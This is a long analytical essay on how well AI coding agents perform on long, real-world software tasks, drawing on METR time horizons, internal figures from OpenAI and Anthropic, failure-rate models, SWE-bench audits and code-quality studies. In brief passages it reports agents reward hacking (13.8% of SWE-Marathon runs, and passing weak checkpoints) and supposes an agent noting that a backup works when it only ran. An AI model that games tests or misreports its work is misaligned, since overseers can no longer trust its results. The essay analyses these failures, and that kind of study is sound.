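The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. Until someone does, the pace of improvement is better established than any particular number of hours.

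The objection most relevant to independent work is that METR's tasks are unlike ordinary work, and METR largely agrees. It writes its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a success condition that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In November it responded to the objection by including work that calls for judgement, and the models did worse on that work than on coding.

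### What happens to the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents finish real work assigned by OpenAI's own staff without human intervention. In October 2026 they finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

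Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company judges success. An AI agent classifies past sessions, estimates how long a person would have taken, and looks for evidence of how the task turned out. A model therefore estimates both task length and success, whereas METR times people and scores the results with programs. OpenAI also leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which probably favours tasks with a clear result, and agents tend to be better at those.

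Over the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Fitting a logistic curve like METR's makes the two sets of results easier to compare. If the success rate is 46% on tasks of about 2.8 hours and 35% on tasks of about 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of the two bands), it would be 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. OpenAI's agents of October 2026 therefore did about as well on its real tasks as GPT-5 had done on METR's tasks fourteen months earlier. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes at 50% and 13 minutes at 80%, so the length of task that agents finish half the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they finish 80% of the time hardly changed.

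Two points are not much to fit a curve to, and the 80% values lie well outside both bands. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a similar result. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into estimates of METR's 80% horizon. For the same models, those estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as on Google's. For the leading model on 1 September, the converted estimate was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's measure badly overstate what agents can do in practice.

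Part of the gap comes from what each side counts. METR's people are new to the project, so a task that takes them a day might take an OpenAI researcher two hours. OpenAI's researchers may also give agents tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses. Naam also inferred the 26.7 hours from other benchmarks; METR did not measure it. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of more than a hundred. Much of the rest probably comes from real tasks being less tidy than benchmark tasks.

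OpenAI's success rates also depend on what people choose to delegate. In a hypothetical case, an agent finishes 60% of the tasks that suit it and 10% of the others. If 26% of the tasks researchers delegate are suitable, it finishes 23% overall. If the researchers learn what it is good at and 72% are suitable, it finishes 46%, so the success rate doubles with no change in the agent.

The rise from 23% to 46% could also understate the improvement, if people give the agents harder tasks as they gain confidence in them. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated more high-level and longer work over the course of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Testing agents on a fixed set of tasks, as METR does, can separate these effects from changes in the agents themselves, which isn't possible with OpenAI's figures.

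People also choose when to intervene. A researcher who corrects an agent after ten minutes can't know whether it would have recovered by itself. Even when an agent finishes a task without intervention, the researcher may still check the result before using it, so the work isn't necessarily autonomous. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", but it defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

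### Code written and work led at Anthropic

Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, as Infobae reported from a securities filing in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In August, Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development, up from under 1% in February.

The two percentages differ so much mainly because one measures who wrote the code and the other measures who led the work. Suppose an engineer plans an experiment, asks Claude to write the 800 lines of code for it, reads the results and decides what to try next. Claude has written all the code, but the engineer has led the work. Research and development also includes much work that produces little code, such as choosing which experiments to run with limited computing power.

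Claude's share of the code also depends on how much code is produced in total. According to the same filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If engineers still typed as much by hand as they did in 2024, that code would be only about 2% of the new total. Claude's share could therefore pass 90% without anybody writing less than before. The 90% figure alone doesn't show that engineers have turned from writing code to directing and reviewing it, although they increasingly have.

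The 26% figure bears more directly on independence, but it is less reliable because it depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models and on a judgment about what counts as leading a piece of work. These weaknesses less easily explain the rise from under 1% in six months, unless the models' way of rating changed over the same period.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

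This is a stricter standard than passing tests, because the work has to satisfy someone who compares it with a professional's. Many of the projects are in fields such as design and video, so we can learn little from the index about software in particular. It also covers self-contained commissions, in which a freelancer delivers a finished product and doesn't have to maintain it or fit it into a system that dozens of colleagues are changing.

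An increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is strong evidence against the idea that models improve only at tests with automatic scoring. But in more than half of the projects, a client who used Fable 5.2's work unchecked would still be worse off than one who hired a professional. The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index. None met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

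### Why checkable work comes first

Models do best on work that a program can check, partly because of how they are trained. Reinforcement learning may require an enormous number of attempts, so the scoring has to be quick, use little compute and be hard to fool. A test suite can score a list-sorting function within a second, but finding out whether a database design will still be convenient in three years requires waiting that long.

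Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because results in those fields can be checked clearly and quickly, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher picks a new direction.

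The check is also useful after training. An agent that can run the tests can read the error message, change the code and try again. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, attempts are independent, and the tests never make a mistake. The agent then has an 83% chance of finding a correct answer within five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵), and it will recognise that answer when it finds it. Without tests, it would have five candidates and no way to choose between them, so its chance of delivering a correct one would stay at 30%. Real attempts are not independent, as shown by the tasks GPT-5 failed every time, and real tests miss some errors. Still, a reliable check can raise a mediocre success rate to a good one without any change to the model.

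In September 2026, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks (METR, 2026). It based this judgment mainly on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic. But METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was not certain of this.

Whether a program can check the result only partly explains which tasks models can finish. Code that serves models to users has measurable speed and output, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded at only a quarter of the tasks involving it. The tests may be slow or incomplete, or the work may depend on unwritten knowledge of a large system.

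Teams of agents can finish very large projects when their work can be checked almost perfectly. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Dozens of agents did the work in 24 days, according to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so an agent could find out whether its piece was valid without asking anybody.

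People still did two essential parts of the job. Axiom's staff directed the agents, and generations of mathematicians had already written the proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents found errors in the proof, most of them minor, but it gave them an unusually complete description of what they had to build. Few software projects start with anything similar; the online shop in the delivery example had only one old test and a customer's complaint.

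## Why does success fall as a task gets longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that it never fixes. That alone would make success fall with length, even if no single step were hard. How steeply it falls depends mainly on how many mistakes the agent fixes and whether one mistake makes others more likely.

### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose a task has n steps, each depending on the ones before, and a single mistake ruins the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, its chance of succeeding is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right succeeds at a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right succeeds about 90% of the time.

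If an agent completes each step with independent probability p, its chance of finishing a task falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. The more reliable agent would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, but it can finish tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Small gains in reliability can therefore produce the large jumps in time horizon that METR has recorded.

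Coding agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the assumption that a single mistake ruins the result is wrong for them. In the delivery example, the agent's first edit made a test fail, and the agent read the failure message and corrected the edit. Suppose an agent with p = 99% repairs nine mistakes in ten. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave a lasting mistake, so it finishes 100 steps about 90% of the time, as if p were 99.9%. If it repaired 99 mistakes in 100, it would finish 99% of the time.

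Alenezi gives the example of 20 steps at 95% each, for which p^n is 36%, and calls p^n an upper bound because errors are often correlated and can cascade. That seems wrong, both because it leaves out recovery and because correlated errors can raise the chance of finishing. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in nine runs out of ten and gets a tenth of the steps wrong in the remaining run. It averages 99% per step but finishes 100 steps 90% of the time, because its mistakes fall in the same few runs. Cascades matter only where recovery is possible, because without it the first mistake already makes the run fail.

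### LeCun's argument that errors must compound

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula in talks in 2023 to argue that language models were doomed. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign, so his argument also applies to later models of the same design.

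The arithmetic is right, but people dispute whether a wrong token is fatal. It may well be when a model writes an answer once and never returns to it, as chatbots mostly did in 2023. An agent can run its code, read the error and rewrite the line, so e should count only the mistakes that remain. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens on a task and succeeds half the time, it makes a fatal mistake about once every 144,000 tokens. Agents write code that doesn't compile and run commands that fail far more often than that, so most of their mistakes must be harmless or repaired.

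Models have also become better at recovering from their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed.

LeCun's formula still implies that an agent with any fixed rate of unrepaired mistakes will fail if the task is long enough. This explains why long tasks are harder than short ones, but it doesn't establish a maximum length for language models, because the formula doesn't specify how long is too long and the rate hasn't stayed fixed. The length of the tasks that METR's agents finish half the time grew from about two hours to about a working week in fifteen months, without the redesign that LeCun thought necessary.

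### Ord's half-life

Counting an agent's steps is awkward, since nobody agrees on what one step is. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring a task in the minutes a person would need and assuming that the agent is equally likely to fail in each of them. Statisticians call the rate of failure among attempts that are still on course the hazard. A constant hazard produces the same curve as radioactive decay:

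S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of finishing a task of length t, and h is the 50% time horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work.

The formula also gives the horizons at other success rates. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. At 99%, the horizon is about 0.0145h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

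On this model, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord estimated the wait at roughly four years, because horizons were then doubling every seven months. METR's latest estimate is a doubling every 3.6 months, which would shorten the wait to a little under two years.

Ord's curve has one fitted parameter and METR's has two, yet Ord judged that his matched the data of early 2025 about as well. It fits the 80% horizons less well. Under his curve, a model's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the ratio was 0.25 (15 minutes to 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across models, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The GPT-5 figures that tdo relayed give 0.18.

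All of these ratios are too low, which means that agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant hazard predicts. For GPT-5, Ord's formula gives a 9% chance of finishing an eight-hour task, while METR's curve gives 27%. Human results differ even more from a constant hazard. People succeeded on about half of METR's tasks at the 1.5-hour mark, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

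Part of the misfit may come from the way METR estimates the horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) concludes that the logistic curve tends to push 80% horizons down and 50% horizons up for recent models, which would make the ratio look too small. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues for a correction in the other direction. Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, and METR's horizons are for a task of typical difficulty. At an 80% success rate, hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it, because the success rate on any task can't exceed 100%. Allowing for this cuts 80% horizons roughly tenfold, which would put GPT-5's at two or three minutes.

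### Does the risk fall during a task?

One way to improve the fit is to let the hazard change during the task. Hamilton (2026) did this with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how things wear out, which adds a number k to the constant-hazard model. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, it was about 0.37.

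Taken at face value, this means that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it survives the first part of a task, and that this is even more true of people. Ord was convinced, and in February 2026 gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, though without much confidence in the replacement. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, each fitting better for seven of fourteen models.

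The curves agree around the middle of the range, where most of the data lie, but diverge at high success rates. The table applies each curve to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of finishing a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 97% |
| METR's curve, as steep as GPT-5's | 7 hours | 8 minutes | 92% |
| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 89% |

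If the hazard is constant, the agent's success rate is about the 97% needed to skip review in the break-even example. On the other two curves, it is well below 97%. Ord finds that the Weibull and METR curves fitted to METR's data give 99% success horizons that differ by a factor of twenty, and calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

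k also may not describe what happens during a task, because mixing easy tasks with hard ones can produce a falling curve. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Each kind has a constant hazard. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. If there were only one kind of task, that would imply 7% on eight-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 29%, nearly all of them easy. An analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent grew more reliable during a task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can never rule it out, since even a hazard that rises during every task can produce them.

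Zhao considers repeated attempts at the same task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rises as the work goes on, the two-hour task is harder. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, makes a similar comparison with four attempts. If the hazard were constant, the horizon for succeeding all four times would be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. In METR's data it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.4, so making a task four times as long lowers an agent's chance of success more than requiring it to succeed at the original task four times.

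Zhao's own estimates point the same way for all five leading models in METR's older data, including o3 and GPT-5, but the result disappears in METR's newer data when Zhao keeps only tasks that METR timed people doing. Runs that failed together for a shared reason, such as a fault in the testing equipment, would also push the estimates in that direction. Zhao tries to avoid this by comparing runs from different batches, but that wouldn't remove the effect of a cause common to all the batches.

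Success may also fall because longer tasks contain different kinds of problems. A four-hour job may include a problem that never comes up in a one-hour job, and the extra human time may understate how much harder the job is for an agent. METR's data can't separate this effect from a risk of failure that builds up during the work, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Separating the two would take an experiment that lengthens a task without making any part of it harder.

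### How one mistake leads to others

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, then showed them a few of those words each turn. The model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. It didn't need outside knowledge or a plan of its own, and the hundredth turn was no harder than the first. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

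Earlier mistakes were part of the reason. When the researchers edited the conversation to put more errors in the model's earlier answers, it made more errors in later turns. This makes sense for a program trained to continue text, because a page of wrong answers is likely to be followed by more wrong answers. The effect also appeared in larger models, but it was mostly absent in models that reason at length before answering, which could also carry out many more steps in one go. Most leading coding agents now use such models, so the effect is probably weaker in them than in the 2025 models that answered without that reasoning. But the experiment involved only sums, and software allows subtler mistakes that later work can build on. An agent that has misread how a function works may write ten files that agree with its misreading, and those files then look like evidence that the reading was right.

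A long record causes trouble even when everything in it is correct. Models don't use all parts of the context window equally well. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that the models of the time made better use of facts at the beginning or end of a long prompt than of those in between. Newer models are much better at finding a single fact, but *Context Rot* (2025), a study by the database company Chroma, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. For a coding agent, the text in the middle may include a rule that the user stated three hours earlier. If the harness has since shortened the conversation, the rule may be gone.

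Some design choices turn out to be mistakes only when the agent reaches a later requirement. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to build its whole ordering system, and the agent stores one delivery charge per order. Every test passes. Forty files later, the agent reaches the requirement that the shop can split an order into two parcels and charge for each. It can now rework the forty files or add an awkward exception, which will get in the way of the next requirement. Gu and colleagues observed that models could not plan a design around a system's future growth. This weakness matters most on long tasks, because more of that growth happens before the work is finished. Repeated changes also make code harder to maintain, even when they succeed. In the simple model, a poor design choice lowers the share of mistakes that the agent repairs, because the agent can't detect the mistake until repairing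 it takes much more work.

An agent also has to determine when its task is finished. Since it ends its own run, it can stop too early or carry on after finishing. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, cites researchers at Northeastern University who traced part of agents' token use to changing solutions that already passed and distrusting the tests they had been given. Each unneeded change wastes money and could break something. Kwa and colleagues similarly noticed that agents did worst where they got no clear feedback or had to find information they had not been given.

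### SWE-Marathon

These problems should be clearest on very long software tasks, which the 2026 benchmark SWE-Marathon was built to test. Bhati reports that the runs used an average of 27.2 million tokens. This total may count some text many times, because a harness resends much of the same text with every request, but it is still far more than fits in a model's context window. No combination of model and harness in the first study succeeded on more than 30% of first attempts. The researchers saw reward hacking in 13.8% of runs.

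An agent can be very reliable at each step and still finish a project only 30% of the time. If a project had 1,000 dependent steps, an agent with that success rate would leave an unrepaired mistake in only about one step in 830. To finish 97% of the time, it would have to reduce that to one in 33,000, a fortyfold improvement. The factor of forty is the same for any number of steps. An agent can therefore look nearly flawless to somebody watching it for ten minutes and still be far from able to deliver the whole project unchecked.

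### Checkpoints, fresh starts and repeated attempts

Because unrepaired mistakes cause failure, the most direct remedy is to look for them before the agent builds on them. Suppose the work on the 100-step task, again at 99% per step, is tested after every ten steps. The agent has about a 90% chance of getting through each ten-step stretch. If it fails, it goes back to the last good version and tries that stretch once more. With a perfect test and independent attempts, its chance of finishing the whole task rises from 37% to 91%, and it repeats only about ten steps on average. Testing only at the end and allowing one complete second attempt would give it a 60% chance and add 63 steps on average.

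A person can act as the checkpoint. In a 2025 Microsoft study that Bhati summarises, 19 developers used an agent on 33 real problems from software projects and solved about half. Developers who worked through a problem with the agent in steps did better than those who handed it over whole. The developers chose how to work, so some of the difference may come from the developers themselves, but it is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

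Each checkpoint needs a good test. If an agent gets past a weak one by reward hacking, it carries its mistake into the next stretch of work, and the mistake has now been marked as passing. Checkpoints also don't help much with a poor design choice, which may pass every test until a later requirement exposes the problem.

A fresh start clears the record of earlier work without changing the task. The agent writes its plan, its decisions and the state of the tests into a file, and a new session begins with that file and an otherwise empty context. The previous session's mistakes are no longer there to lead to more mistakes, and the rule from three hours ago can go at the top of the file. Codex does something similar when it automatically shortens long conversations. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives good reason to expect this to help, but the gain depends on how good the notes are.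 If the agent records that the backup works when it has only checked that the backup ran, the new session lacks the evidence that might have shown otherwise.

Running several attempts and keeping the best one helps less than you might expect, because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Zhao notes that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. On tasks of around two hours, for example, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of them and failed every time on another third. Suppose it succeeded half the time on the rest. Making six attempts at each task, with a perfect check to identify a correct one, would then raise its success rate from 50% to about 66%. Six independent attempts at 50% each would have raised it to 98%.

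Dividing a long task among several agents gives each one a shorter task, but they then have to fit the pieces together. CooperBench, from Stanford and SAP Labs, tests this with more than 600 coding tasks that require agents to coordinate. According to Bhati, agents were about 30% less successful when they worked together than when one agent did both parts. They communicated poorly, departed from what they had agreed, and misunderstood what their partners were doing. The agents that formalised the classification of finite simple groups probably avoided much of this because each theorem stated exactly what the other parts of the proof could use, and Lean rejected any piece that didn't fit.

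## Why is code that passes its tests often not ready to use?

Unlike Lean, which checks every step of a proof, a test suite only runs a program on a few chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Code can therefore pass every test and still fail on other inputs, let an attacker in, or be so tangled that it is hard to change. Code written by people has these faults too, but most studies that compare it with code written by language models find fewer of them.

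### A change that passes every test

Suppose a customer of the online shop pastes in the discount code SPRING10 with a space at the end, and the checkout page refuses it. An agent edits the checkout page to remove spaces and adds a test for that case, and the whole test suite passes.

A maintainer would still send the change back. Customers who use the shop's phone app have the same problem, because the app sends codes to the server by another route, which the agent didn't change and no test covers. The agent also wrote a function for tidying up codes when the project already had one. If the shop later decides to accept codes in lower case, somebody will have to remember to change both.

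Passing tests show only that the program gave the expected answers for the inputs they tried. An eight-character code made of letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possible values, and the test suite might try five. The expected answers can also be wrong, as may have happened with the old test in the delivery example. And ordinary tests check what code does, so passing them is little evidence that a person could easily read or change it.

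### How SWE-bench scores an agent

Much of the evidence that models can program comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023 that relies entirely on tests. Each problem comes from a real issue (a bug report or a request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and produces a patch (a set of edits).

The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue, while those in the second already pass and should keep passing. The agent gets credit only if every test passes, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

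Some of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had 1,699 of them each reviewed by three engineers and kept 500. Laboratories usually quoted a new model's score on this version, called SWE-bench Verified. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting it.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Often the tests required a detail that was not in the issue. For one problem from the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch fails if it gives the function any other name. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description.

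Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identifying number.

The audit implies that at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, while Epoch AI estimated 5% to 10%. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% and Claude Mythos Preview 93.9%, according to Digital Applied (2026), which left little room to tell the best models apart. Even if Fable 5 solved every sound problem, it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. It might have passed some of those by guessing a name correctly, but passing so many suggests that it remembered published fixes or that the audit counted some sound problems as flawed.

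OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose quickly too, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Human reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, so a test score can be too high as well as too low.

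### What maintainers thought of passing patches

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

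Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches written by humans that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The reviewers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was clearly worse on quality than the Claude models.

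This lowers p in the break-even calculation. If an agent passes the tests on 70% of tasks and maintainers would accept half of that work, p is 35%. Delegating with review still saves time in the example, where the threshold is 17%, but anyone who used the benchmark score as p would think it was twice as high as it is.

The human patches did better, but human developers usually revise their work after feedback, whereas the agents had one attempt. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and doesn't treat the result as a limit on what models can do. However, it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

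It is harder to say whether newer models have narrowed the gap. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis of METR's data, finds that a constant acceptance rate fits the data better than a rising one and concludes that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The data cover only five models, which is too few to support that conclusion, and none of them is from 2026.

Snorkel AI's more recent *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from twelve open-source projects. It reports how often an agent's work passes every correctness check, and how often it also meets a quality standard. The last column below divides the second figure by the first.

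| Model | Correct | Correct and well made | Share of correct work that is well made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

These scores, from November 2026, suggest that the gap is closing. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, all of the improvement was in quality. But two language models judge quality by comparing each patch with an expert's, and their threshold is fairly lenient, so maintainers might accept fewer patches.

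### How often merged code needs a fix

Even after a maintainer approves a change, faults can appear once it is in use. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people, all merged into popular open-source projects, and looked for later changes that repaired them within 30 days. A repair counted only if it touched one of the same files and if the researchers, or a language model whose judgments they had tested, confirmed that it fixed something the first change introduced.

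The main comparison covered agent and human changes that could be followed over the same period. Of the agents' changes, 3.68% needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% interval: 1.10 to 2.39).

A difference of about 13 fixes per thousand changes is small, and more than 96% of the agents' merged changes had no confirmed fix within the month. When agents' work needed repair, the same agent made 69.6% of the repairs and people made 27.4%. These figures support the view that agents can do more than produce first drafts.

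The same results also support keeping a person involved. The agents' changes needed more repairs even though someone had already chosen to merge them. The study records who wrote each repair but not who noticed the fault or asked for the fix, so an agent that wrote a repair may still have been working under a person's supervision.

Worse code may not fully explain the difference. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, so some faults may have been missed because nobody checked the code. The rates are minimums, because the method misses slow repairs and repairs made in other files. Within a repository, an agent's change with ten times as many commits (saved steps) had about six times the odds of needing a fix, so a high commit count was an early warning sign.

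The agents made their changes between December 2024 and July 2025, so we can't tell from the study whether changes made by the models of late 2026 still need more repairs than people's do.

### What happens when an agent keeps extending its own code

Most benchmarks test an agent on a single change to a codebase that people designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build on their own code. Each of its 36 problems starts with an empty folder and adds requirements over three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages add other programming languages, searches by the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. An agent that wrote every function to handle only Python at the first stage has a lot to rewrite at the second.

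At each stage, the agent sees only the code it has already written, not the tests or its earlier conversation. A stage counts as solved if the program passes all the tests for that stage and every earlier one. None of the 15 models in the first study solved a whole problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of stages.

The researchers also measured how the code deteriorated. One measure, which they call erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They give each function a weight:

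weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is roughly the number of branches in the function plus one. Erosion is the share of the program's total weight that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten functions of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 2. The large function weighs 160 and the small ones weigh 8 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%.

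The agents' code averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of the repositories. In one program, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. Repetition and padding made up 44% of the lines in the agents' code, compared with 19% in the repositories.

Human code scores better on these measures, but the comparison is rough. The human repositories contain different programs, many of them much larger, and one commit is probably a smaller step than one stage of a problem. No human programmers attempted the 36 problems, so nobody knows what share of stages a person would solve under the same strict rule.

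Instructions made the initial code much better. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, the average erosion of its code fell from 49% to 21%, below the human average. But it solved fewer stages (9.2%), and in most cases the code still got worse at about the same rate as without them.

Newer models have improved unevenly. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 16.3% of stages completed, only three stages more than GPT-5.5. At its highest effort setting, about 16% of its lines were repetitive or padded, slightly less than in the human repositories, but erosion was still 56%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest erosion of the newer models, at 47%. The latest models write much tidier lines than those of early 2026 but still put too much into a few functions, which is likely to make an agent's next change harder.

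### Security flaws

Code that passes its tests can still be insecure, because tests usually check that a program does what honest users want, and attackers try things that nobody thought to test. Suppose the online shop lets customers look up their orders by email address, and an agent writes code that pastes the address straight into a database command. A test that enters `ann@example.com` gets Ann's orders and passes. But an attacker can enter text that the database treats as part of the command, and get everybody's orders.

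Some of the best 2026 evidence comes from SWE-chat, a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents. Bhati reports that code written by agents had more security vulnerabilities than code written by people. People kept only 44% of the agents' code in their commits.

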